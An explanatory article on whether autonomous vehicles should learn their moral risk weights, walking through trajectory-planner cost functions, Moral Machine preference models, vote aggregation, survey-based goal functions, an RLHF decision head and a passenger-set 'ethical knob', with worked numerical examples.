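# Should self-driving cars update their moral priorities from experience? Learning risk weights from users, crashes and changing norms

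## What are a car's moral priorities, and what would it mean to learn them?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses software to detect what is on the road, predict where other people will move and choose a path. Every path exposes some people to more danger and others to less. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room drives closer to whatever is on its other side. The engineers who write the software therefore decide, intentionally or not, how the car divides danger between its passengers and everybody else. A car's moral priorities are the numbers it uses to make that division.

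Engineers can set these numbers once and keep them fixed. Some researchers have proposed instead to estimate them from what people say they want, what happens in crashes and how people actually drive, and to update them as this evidence changes. To judge this proposal, we need to know how the car uses the numbers.

### How a planner turns danger into a choice

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path. A well-documented example is the ethical trajectory planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate trajectories, each combining a path with the car's speed along it. It estimates how each candidate would affect each road user, scores the candidates and carries out the one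 with the best score.

The estimate rests on risk, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, for one road user and one possible manoeuvre. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts, for every other road user, a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The severity comes from a harm model on a scale from 0 (a collision that hurts nobody) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). For a collision between A and B, the model first works out how abruptly A's speed changes:

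Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula turns the change of speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

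The constants c₀, c₁ and c_area (which depends on where the impact falls) come from two statistical fits to American crash records, one for people inside vehicles and the other for pedestrians and cyclists. Both fits use the probability of at least a serious injury as the measure of harm and, by design, exclude age and sex.

The planner then compares each candidate's risk with a maximum acceptable level. Overtaking a cyclist may exceed this limit, for example, while staying behind does not. The candidates within the limit are scored by the cost function, a formula that adds up weighted risks and other costs, including those for comfort and progress towards the destination. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the planner scores them on risk alone.

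### Three principles and their weights

The risk part of the cost function is where the moral priorities sit. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, had already proposed its core:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

J is the cost of a trajectory. Each w is a risk weight, a number that sets how much one party's risk or one moral consideration counts when the vehicle compares manoeuvres. The planner's version has the following terms.

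- J_B, the total-risk or "Bayes" term, adds up the risks of all road users and divides by their number. It follows the utilitarian idea that the best action is the one with the least harm overall.
- J_E, the equality term, takes the difference in risk between every pair of road users and averages these differences.
- J_M, the worst-off or "maximin" term, is the greatest harm that any one person could suffer on that trajectory, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Its ancestor is John Rawls's theory of justice.

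The planner also has a responsibility term, which discounts the risk to people who create danger themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The discount never reaches 100%, so their risk always counts.

No term is acceptable alone, as counterexamples in the 2021 paper show. Minimising total risk leaves out how that risk is distributed. Under the equality term, a path on which two people certainly die ranks above one on which one of them has a 1% chance of a trivial injury and the other has no risk, because the two people's risks are equal on the first path. Under the worst-off term, a certain harm of 0.99 to everyone in a crowd ranks above a 1% chance of a harm of 1 to one person. The terms are weighted and combined so that each can limit the others.

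But equal weights do not give the terms equal influence. Suppose there are only two road users, and the only danger is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision that would do one of them a harm of 0.5. Then J_B is 0.00025, J_E is 0.0005 and J_M, with γ = 1, is 0.5. The worst-off term, J_M, is far larger than the others because it leaves out the probability of the collision. The exponent γ is there to shrink it (with γ = 10 it falls to about 0.001). Anyone who wants to learn the weights must therefore define the terms first, since a weight estimated under one definition cannot simply be reused under another.

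### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic and others are handmade emergencies. They cover city, country and motorway driving in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers weighted all the principles equally, as an example rather than a recommendation. They compared the result with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed scripts and did not react to the car.

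Almost all risks were near zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest in each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same and markedly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because a collision hurts them more.

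The results are less clear for harm in the crashes that actually occurred in the simulation. Harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and the selfish planner, which the researchers attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The planner minimises the same kind of risk estimate that the researchers use to grade it, so the crash totals are a more independent check, and they do not establish an advantage over a selfish car. As of February 2023, the planner had been tested only in simulation, with road tests on a research vehicle named EDGAR still to come, according to the Technical University of Munich, where the team works (TUM, 2023).

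The planner also drew criticism on ethical grounds. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to it in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) sums up the objection to a four-principle planner of this kind, which is that it takes some principles out of their context and that they may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The conflict is not much of a problem, since a weighted sum is a way of handling conflicting principles. The complaint about context is harder to dismiss, because Rawls offered his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and applying it to a lane change requires a further argument.

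Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection, that such a planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A driver whom the car overtakes through the blind spot may reasonably feel endangered even if the car's sensors have everything in view. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that counted only the car's perspective with one that balanced the perspectives of all road users. The balanced planner raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The researchers had to assign by hand how uncertain the others were about the car's next move, so the size of the gain depends on their assumptions. They also fault the earlier planner for overlooking that one collision can hurt the two parties very differently. This criticism seems overstated, since the harm formula above gives the lighter party the greater change of speed.

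### A worked example: swerve or go straight

The planner's weights apply to principles, but weights can also apply to people. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that would let passengers set how much their own life counts. In its example, the car can swerve, which kills its passenger with probability 0.5, or go straight, which kills a pedestrian with probability 0.9. The passenger's life has weight w and the pedestrian's has weight 1 − w. With w = 0.6, the weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves even though the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's.

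The choice flips where the costs are equal, at 0.5w = 0.9(1 − w), which gives w = 9/14, or about 0.643.

| Passenger weight w | Cost of swerving | Cost of going straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 9/14 ≈ 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.321 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Go straight |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.64 doesn't change what the car does here, but raising it further to 0.65 changes which of two people faces death.

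The three-principle formula behaves differently in this case. Counting a death as a harm of 1, J_B is 0.25 for swerving and 0.45 for going straight, J_E is 0.5 and 0.9, and J_M is 1 for either. Swerving has the lower weighted total whenever w_B or w_E is above zero, and no positive weights can reverse that, because the formula counts every person alike. So a proposal to "learn the car's moral weights" may mean learning how to trade total risk against equality, or learning whose life counts for more. The second is much more contentious, and some countries restrict it by law.

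### Why the cyclist matters more than the dilemma

The example is useful for its arithmetic, but few drivers ever face it. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that such dilemmas misdescribe the machine. A self-driving car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, revising each as new observations arrive, rather than a single choice with known results. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, similarly argue that public safety depends on the accumulated effect of how cars follow other vehicles, handle busy junctions and yield to pedestrians.

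Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this in their 2021 paper with a car that drives between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the truck puts more risk on the car's passenger, and moving towards the cyclist puts more on the cyclist. Suppose, with invented figures, that the passenger and the cyclist each face a risk of 4 in a million if the car is near the truck, and that the passenger faces 1 in a million and the cyclist 6 if it is near the cyclist. Assume also that the worst possible collision is equally bad at either position, so that J_M cancels out. Average risk is then 4 in a million near the truck and 3.5 near the cyclist, while the difference between the two people's risks is 0 near the truck and 5 near the cyclist. A car that minimises total risk moves towards the cyclist. If w_B is 1 and the equality weight is above 0.1, the car moves towards the truck instead.

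Nobody would notice this in a single pass, but if a fleet passes cyclists ten million times a year, the position near the cyclist spares passengers the equivalent of 30 cases of the greatest harm and adds 20 for cyclists. Regulators have dealt with such transfers of risk before. The European Union banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they made collisions worse for pedestrians and cyclists.

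### The basic update rule

Learning a weight, in its simplest form, means moving it part of the way towards a new estimate:

new weight = old weight + step size × (estimate − old weight)

The step size lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the weight never changes, and at 1 the latest estimate replaces it entirely. In between, older evidence gradually loses influence.

If the passenger weight starts at 0.6 and new evidence repeatedly points to 0.7, a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.61, then 0.619, and to about 0.641 after five updates. The car would still swerve at that point, but the sixth update brings the weight to about 0.647, past the threshold, and the car would then go straight. With a step size of 0.5, the first update brings the weight to 0.65 and the car would go straight immediately, even if the estimate of 0.7 was a fluke of a small sample. A smaller step size protects against noise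 but slows learning, and the car's behaviour still changes abruptly when the weight crosses the threshold.

The rule can run in two settings. Online learning changes a system's parameters while it is in use, as new data arrive. In a release update, engineers learn and test the change away from the road, then send it to the whole fleet as a new software version. The arithmetic may be identical, but engineers preparing a release can run the candidate weight through test scenarios, notice that the car now hits a pedestrian instead of swerving, and hold the weight back. A car that learns online may cross the threshold between one trip and the next, before anyone has checked the result. If each car learns from its own experience, two cars of the same model may also end up on opposite sides of the threshold. Geisslinger and colleagues claim that explicit risk formulas let investigators reconstruct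 after an accident why the car acted as it did. With online learning, this would hold only if the car also recorded the weights it had at that moment.

Some methods described as ethical learning leave the car's moral priorities unchanged. Li and Okhrin train a driving policy on recorded traffic by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. An ethical risk cost, calculated from collision probability and harm, counts against the reward. During training, a multiplier on that cost rises when the accumulated risk exceeds a set limit and falls when the risk is below it. The multiplier is learned, but the engineers chose the limit it enforces, so the car learns to follow the priorities it is given, not what those priorities should be.

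### What each kind of evidence can show

The update rule accepts any estimate, good or bad, so a great deal depends on where the estimate comes from.

User input, such as survey answers or a passenger's settings, shows preferences. Geisslinger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that studies of users' ethical intuitions could supply the weights for personal settings, and Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, set the planner's weights using a user study called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Answers about what a driver ought to do are also evidence of an injunctive norm, meaning what people in a community think one ought to do. Roff would conclude no more than this from the answers, because asking people about dilemmas establishes what they think, which may differ from what morality requires. An optimising system cannot settle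 what morality requires, since someone has to specify what counts as right before the system can optimise for it.

Crash records can correct the constants in the harm model or the probability that a manoeuvre ends in a death, but they do not contain the value of w. Such corrections can change the car's conduct without changing its priorities. Contissa and colleagues give an example. If the probability of killing the pedestrian is 0.7 rather than 0.9, the weighted harm of going straight is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is less than the 0.30 for swerving, so the car goes straight with the passenger's weight still at 0.6. An observer might conclude that the car had become more selfish, although only its forecast had changed.

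The way people drive shows a descriptive norm, which is what people in a community commonly do. If most drivers in a town squeeze past cyclists, a car that learned from them would do the same, even though those drivers might call it wrong when asked. Citing Amitai and Oren Etzioni, Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a car learns what is common from watching people, not what is ethical.

The evidence on learned moral weights in the industry is thin and second-hand. Geisslinger and colleagues report a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk, and a 2016 Mercedes-Benz announcement that its self-driving cars would prioritize the safety of occupants over that of pedestrians. Both concern whom the car protects, but neither, as reported, mentions learning that priority from data. These examples are too old and too few to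 settle whether any manufacturer does so now.

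## How can weights be learned from the public's judgments?

Few people could say what numerical weight a planner should give to equality of risk, but almost anyone can say which of two outcomes is worse. Researchers therefore collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes and fit a preference model, a statistical model that predicts which outcome people would choose. The weights are the values that make the model's predictions match people's actual choices most closely.

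Five research projects have applied this idea to self-driving cars, using judgments from as few as two people and as many as 1.3 million. All five produced software and results from computer tests. The researchers do not report putting their software in a vehicle or updating it with later judgments, so we have to infer what an update would involve from how each method works.

### From a choice to a weight

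The simplest preference model is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome a score s, and the probability that a person chooses outcome A over outcome B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose that option A kills one pedestrian, option B kills two, and each death has a weight of −0.8. The scores are −0.8 and −1.6, the gap is 0.8, and the model predicts that 69% of people will choose A. A common way to fit the model is to adjust the weight after each answer, in proportion to the difference between the answer (1 for A, 0 for B) and the prediction. With a step size of 0.5, an answer of A moves the weight by 0.5 × (1 − 0.69), or about 0.155, to −0.955, and the prediction rises to 72%. An answer of B moves the weight by 0.345,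 to −0.455, and the prediction falls to 61%. The unexpected answer has more than twice the effect of the expected one. Over many answers, the weight settles near the value at which the prediction matches the observed share. If 80 people in 100 choose A, the gap settles near ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

A fitted score reflects how predictably people choose, not how much they think is at stake. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) discuss a similar model for allocating kidneys and point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. If all 100 respondents would rather scratch a car than bruise a pedestrian, the gap between the two fitted scores has no upper limit, even if none of them thinks a bruise is a great harm.

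A planner that multiplies harm by probability needs rates of exchange between risks, such as how much extra risk of a broken leg is acceptable to avoid a given risk of death. People's survey choices can reveal these rates only if the survey varies the amounts of harm and the probabilities being traded.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In each session, it shows a visitor 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group and spares another, and the visitor picks the outcome they prefer. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults.

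The groups contain any mixture of 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. Twenty-two features describe each outcome to the model: one count for each character, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Some dilemmas test one contrast, such as old against young, while others mix the characters at random. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, the strongest preferences worldwide were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

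The Moral Machine's design leaves out most of what a planner deals with. Every death is certain, so the answers contain no information about probabilities or injuries. The car also cannot brake, so the survey could not have detected a preference for emergency stops. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this gave the best result overall.

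Thapa, Griffith and Rathore made the most direct use of the data in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected the dilemmas in which visitors chose between one person and a group of two to five, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. They treated the resulting strength as a degree of belief in utilitarianism rather than an ethics of duty, and gave it to a simulated agent that could divert a trolley on a small grid. Under one rule for combining the two theories, the agent diverted the trolley whenever it threatened two or more people, and under another, only when it threatened three or more.

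Inferring people's moral theories from their choices is questionable, because someone who saves five people rather than one need not be a utilitarian. Most moral theories give some weight to the number of people saved. The researchers had also set by hand how bad each action is under each theory, so the public's choices determined only the balance between fixed, oversimplified versions of two theories.

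### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to use all of the features and let the public's preferences decide whole dilemmas. Their data were 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, whom they call voters. The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from each voter.
2. Fit a separate preference model to each voter's answers.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
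4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to hold a vote among the available options.

The second step uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is related to Bradley-Terry and assumes that chance variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each voter has a list of weights β, one for each feature. An outcome with features x scores β·x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The probability that the voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability using the normal distribution. The third step takes the plain average of all the voters' weights. This happens in advance because running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency.

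The fourth step appears to require a choice of voting rule, and well-known rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. The researchers avoid this problem with an idea they call swap-dominance. Take any ballot that ranks A above B, and exchange A and B while leaving everything else in place. If the original ballot is always at least as common as the exchanged one, A swap-dominates B. For example, suppose voters rank three options as follows:

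| Ballot with A above B | Share | Same ballot with A and B exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | B, A, C | 20% |
| A, C, B | 15% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 15% | C, B, A | 10% |

In every row the ballot on the left is more common, so A swap-dominates B. The researchers proved that a voting rule cannot elect B and reject A if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. They also proved that, under their model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. The car can therefore calculate a score for each option and choose the highest-scoring one, which every common voting rule would also elect.

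So the "vote" in the car is a weighted sum, much like a planner's cost function with the sign reversed. The democratic part of the procedure is the earlier averaging, and the car counts no ballots when it decides.

Averaging can also produce a choice that most voters disagree with. Suppose two voters each have a score gap of 1 in favour of A, so that each would choose A 84% of the time, and a third has a gap of 3 in favour of B and would almost never choose A. On average, the three would choose A 56% of the time. But the summary model selects B, because the third voter's more consistent preference has a larger gap, which brings the average to (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or −0.33.

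The researchers measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count, a rule that awards points by rank, applied to a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. The average is therefore a good shortcut for the individual models, but the researchers did not test on the Moral Machine data whether those models represent the voters accurately.

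The average voter gave about 14 answers, which may be too few to estimate the model's 23 weights accurately (one for each of the 22 features and one for the total number of characters). In simulations with only ten features and 20 artificial voters, the learned models picked the correct group winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, accuracy after 30 answers fell to 74.6%. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters, which is plausible for random errors but not for errors that many people share. They also cite a related project with a Pittsburgh food charity, where many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. But those participants were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the problem well.

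The researchers ask whether gender and profession should influence who lives and who dies. The method gives these features a weight because the survey included them. The researchers also restrict the vote to cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

Updating this system would be simple. When one more voter joins N existing ones, the new average is

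new average = old average + 1/(N + 1) × (new voter's weights − old average)

Adding new voters to the average follows the basic update rule, with a step size that shrinks as voters accumulate. Engineers could send out the new average as a release update, but with 1.3 million voters already counted, it would hardly move. If 100,000 new voters joined, they would make up 7.1% of the total. If their average weight on some feature were 0.7 and the old average were 0.6, the combined weight would be about 0.607. A system meant to follow changing values would have to let old votes expire, and someone would have to decide how long a vote should count.

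### Borrowing from the group

If 14 answers are too few to describe a person, researchers can ask more questions or fill the gaps with what is known about the person's group. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) take the second approach in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*.

They first reduce the number of weights. A table of zeros and ones translates the Moral Machine's 24 characters and circumstances into 18 more abstract features, such as "old", "female" or "doctor". An answer about an old man then also provides information about old women. A person's score for an outcome is again a weighted sum, and the probability of choosing to swerve has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry model:

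P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

U is the score of swerving minus the score of staying on course. What is new is the assumption about where the weights come from. Each person's list of weights is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average:

w_person ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The matrix Σ records how much members of the group differ in the weight they give each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who give infants a high weight usually do the same for pregnant women, an answer about an infant shifts the estimates for both. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model because it has one layer for individuals and another for the group, and because it starts from prior assumptions and revises them using the data.

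A simplified example with one weight shows how the borrowing works. Suppose the group's average weight for sparing the young is 1, and individuals' weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One member's answers alone suggest a weight of 2, but that estimate has a variance of 0.75 because there are so few answers. The best estimate is then 1.25, which is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or one quarter, of the way from the group's average to the personal figure. If further answers still suggest a weight of 2 but cut the personal variance to 0.25, the fraction rises to one half and the estimate to 1.5. The fewer answers a person has given, the closer their estimated weight stays to the group's average. The full model estimates all the weights for everyone at once.

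Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with 99 Danish respondents, who had given 1,287 answers between them. For the main test, they drew on 10,000 people who had each completed 13 dilemmas. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five, with groups of between four and 128 people. They compared it with three simpler models:

- a single set of weights for everybody, with one weight for each character
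- a single set of weights for everybody, using the abstract features
- separate weights for each person, with no connection between people

The hierarchical model's predictions improved steadily as the group grew, while the unconnected model's did not, because other people's answers have no effect on it. This is evidence that other people's answers help predict an individual's. Unlike the 98.2% figure for the voting system, it comes from comparing predictions with choices people actually made. But those choices were on five more dilemmas from the same website, usually answered in the same sitting.

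Kim and colleagues found that response times also carry information about people's preferences. Among 1,727 American respondents, answers came faster, on average, when the model was more certain of the choice, so a quick answer may indicate a wide gap between the options. The researchers planned to use response times in the learning itself. Kim's thesis from the same year, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats them as one of three ways to infer values from few answers, along with abstract features and group membership. A slow answer on an unsupervised website could also mean that the respondent was interrupted, which is presumably why the researchers dropped responses that took longer than two minutes.

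Bayesian models suit updating, at least in principle, because the conclusions from one round of data can serve as the starting assumptions for the next. The model would start a new user with the group's weights and adjust them as the user gave answers, and the group's average would shift as its members changed. The 2018 study did not test this, and it treats all answers as if they came from the same moment. To track changing values, the model would also need an assumption about how fast they drift. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2017), which set out the theory of moral learning behind the model, does cover moral change, but even rapid change in that theory takes a few generations, far longer than car software takes to change.

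Somebody must also decide who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues mention countries, cultures and regions. The choice affects people with unusual views, because the model pulls their estimated values towards the group's until they have given enough answers to outweigh the group's influence. The model predicts what each person would choose but has no rule for combining many people's values into one decision. The researchers suggest using Noothigattu and colleagues' method for that.

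### An ethical goal function from 87 people

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) examines which morally relevant aspects of an outcome matter most, whereas participants in the Moral Machine choose who should be spared. An ethical goal function is a formula that scores outcomes by these aspects, with weights estimated from people's choices.

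The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and kept 87 after checks for inattention. About four in five were students, and about the same share were between 18 and 24 years old. Each made 24 choices from a pool of 30. A choice set out two possible actions by the car as short texts in a table, and participants could also reject both. The actions differed in six attributes, each with four levels:

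- physical harm
- psychological harm
- moral responsibility, meaning how far the victim had caused the danger
- fair innings, meaning how much of a full life the victim had already lived
- legality of the car's action
- environmental harm

Gros and colleagues separated "critical" choices, in which both actions led to severe injury or death, from "non-critical" ones with no physical harm or a minor injury. They never mixed the two, because they expected physical harm to drown out everything else. The goal function follows the same division. If one action falls in the lower harm group, the car takes it. If both fall in the same group, the car compares weighted sums of the attributes, using one set of weights for critical situations and another for non-critical ones. The weights come from a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

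P(A) = e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B) + e^(U_neither))

The experiment did not test the goal function's first rule, because no participant saw a choice between the two harm groups. The researchers based that rule on a pilot study with ten people.

Selected weights from the fitted models are as follows. A negative number means that the level made an action less likely to be chosen.

| Attribute level | Critical choices | Non-critical choices |
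|---|---|---|
| No physical harm | Not offered | +1.09 |
| Minor injury | Not offered | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Severe injury | +0.455 | Not offered |
| Death | −0.697 | Not offered |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim not responsible for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Severe traffic violation by the car | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The weight for severe injury is probably positive because critical choices offered only severe injury or death, not because people wanted the car to injure somebody. Adding the same amount to both weights would not change any choice between two actions, so only the difference between them, 1.152, is meaningful. With everything else equal, the model predicts that 76% of people would choose the severe injury over the death, which is reasonable, if lower than one might hope. But if an engineer copied +0.455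 into a cost function in which "no harm" counts as zero, the car would choose severe injury over no harm. The researchers' own design prevents this with its rule about harm groups.

The result is more troubling when one action severely injures a person and involves a severe traffic violation, while another kills a person but is fully legal. If the remaining attributes are the same, the first action scores 0.455 − 1.87, or about −1.42, and the second scores −0.70, so the goal function would select the fatal action. The participants probably did not want this. All of them said that physical harm should always count, but only 13% said the same of legality, and 21% said that legality should never count.

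Part of the trouble may be statistical, because 13 pairs of estimated weights in the critical model were so strongly correlated (above 0.8 in absolute value) that they could barely be estimated separately. The researchers then removed or merged attribute levels until about 14 weights remained in each model. The accuracy figure comes from these reduced models, while the table comes from the fuller ones.

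That figure is 63.8%, against 50% for guessing between two actions. It is the average of five rounds, whose results ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%. In each round, the researchers fitted the models to part of the data and tested them on the rest. The goal function therefore reflects some pattern in the choices, but it still gets more than one in three wrong.

Disagreement among the participants explains some of the errors, because one set of weights cannot match people who choose differently in the same situation. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. They obtained 0.29. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones, but those thresholds were designed for people applying the same coding scheme, where disagreement is a mistake.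 Gros and colleagues argue that the disagreement here mostly reflects real differences in values, and the attention checks partly support this. But some participants also said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. Either way, the weights describe the middle of a divided group, and 87 people on one campus cannot represent Dutch society.

Updating the weights would mean running a new survey and estimating them again, which the researchers propose to do as part of a wider feedback procedure. It would be hard to tell a change in values from a change in the sample. In critical choices, harm to a victim who had lived very little of their life had a weight of −1.30 with a p-value of 0.05, which implies a standard error of about 0.66. If a second survey of the same size had the same error, the weight would have to move by about 1.8, more than its own size, before the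 usual test could distinguish the change from chance. A survey of this size could therefore miss the change even if people stopped giving the young any special weight, and a manufacturer that updated its cars after each survey would mostly be responding to random differences between samples.

### Training a driving policy on two people's judgments

In all the methods so far, an engineer can read the weights. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to act on human judgments directly, so the priorities are spread through the network's parameters. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to make chatbots behave as people prefer.

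When braking can no longer prevent a collision, the Ethical Decision Head would take over from the rest of the driving software and choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and how many pedestrians stood in each direction. They trained it on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. The numbers match the format of CARLA, a driving simulator, but the experiment included no simulated driving.

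Two raters judged which action in each pair of the car's possible actions was more ethically appropriate. One network, the reward model, learned to score actions so that the Bradley-Terry formula reproduced these judgments. Another network, the policy, then learned by trial and error to choose actions with a high reward. The learned score made up 70% of that reward, and fixed safety terms made up the other 30%. The researchers chose this split, which is also a moral weight, without asking the raters.

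To grade the policy, the researchers labelled each scenario with the action that would kill or injure the fewest pedestrians. After two million training steps, the policy chose that action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the full set of 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set.

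When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the policy on the fixed reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That figure comes from the training curve and could not come from a single pass over 40 scenarios, so it is not exactly comparable with the 42.5%. The difference is still large enough to suggest that the learned reward caused the failure. A control condition also suggests this, because the policy learned the correct answer without difficulty when it was always to stay on course.

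Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the policy faithfully learned what people reward in practice. Their raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over steering harm towards someone else, even when steering would have meant fewer victims. If so, the 42.5% result does not show that the policy failed to learn from people, because the labels follow a theory that the raters did not share.

But overfitting could also explain the divergence. After analysing the rewards, the researchers attribute it to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the judgments, which means it had learned accidents of the sample. The policy also swerved right but never left, whereas a dislike of steering harm towards others should apply equally to both sides. No moral preference explains that asymmetry unless the scenarios differed systematically between left and right. Measuring how often the policy agreed with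 the raters on new pairs would settle the question, but the researchers do not report this.

Even a policy that copied its two raters perfectly would reveal little about other people's judgments. Suppose a population is evenly divided on whether a car should sacrifice its passenger. Two people picked at random will agree half the time, and their agreement will look like a consensus. Their answers can't show whether a shared view is common or a coincidence, because estimating how much people differ requires a larger sample. These raters also came from the same college population, and the researchers chose them because they had no formal training in ethical theory. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding applies only to this pair, although they write in their summary about what "humans" reward.

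To update the Ethical Decision Head, engineers would collect new judgments, retrain the reward model and then retrain the policy. They could not look up which weight had changed or calculate the point at which the car would start to act differently. They would have to compare how the old and new policies behaved across a large set of scenarios. Even if a policy left out an entire manoeuvre, such as swerving left, they would discover this only if some of the scenarios required it.

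## Could each passenger's settings teach the car?

The preference models described so far combine many people's judgments about other people's accidents. Passengers could instead choose the weights for their own journeys, and those choices could serve as the data. Contissa and colleagues developed the first half of this idea, an ethical knob that the passenger sets and the car follows if it cannot avoid an accident. This design involves no learning unless a manufacturer collects the settings and adjusts the fleet to match them, or software sets the knob in the passenger's place.

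### What the knob controls

In its simplest form, the knob has three positions. The altruist position puts other people's lives above the passenger's, the egoist position does the reverse, and the impartial position counts every life equally.

| The car's options | Altruist | Impartial | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course and kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill its passenger | Swerve | Preset default or random choice | Stay on course |
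| Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger | Swerve | Swerve | Stay on course |
| Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

The position makes no difference in the last row because the passenger is in no danger there, so the car simply minimises deaths.

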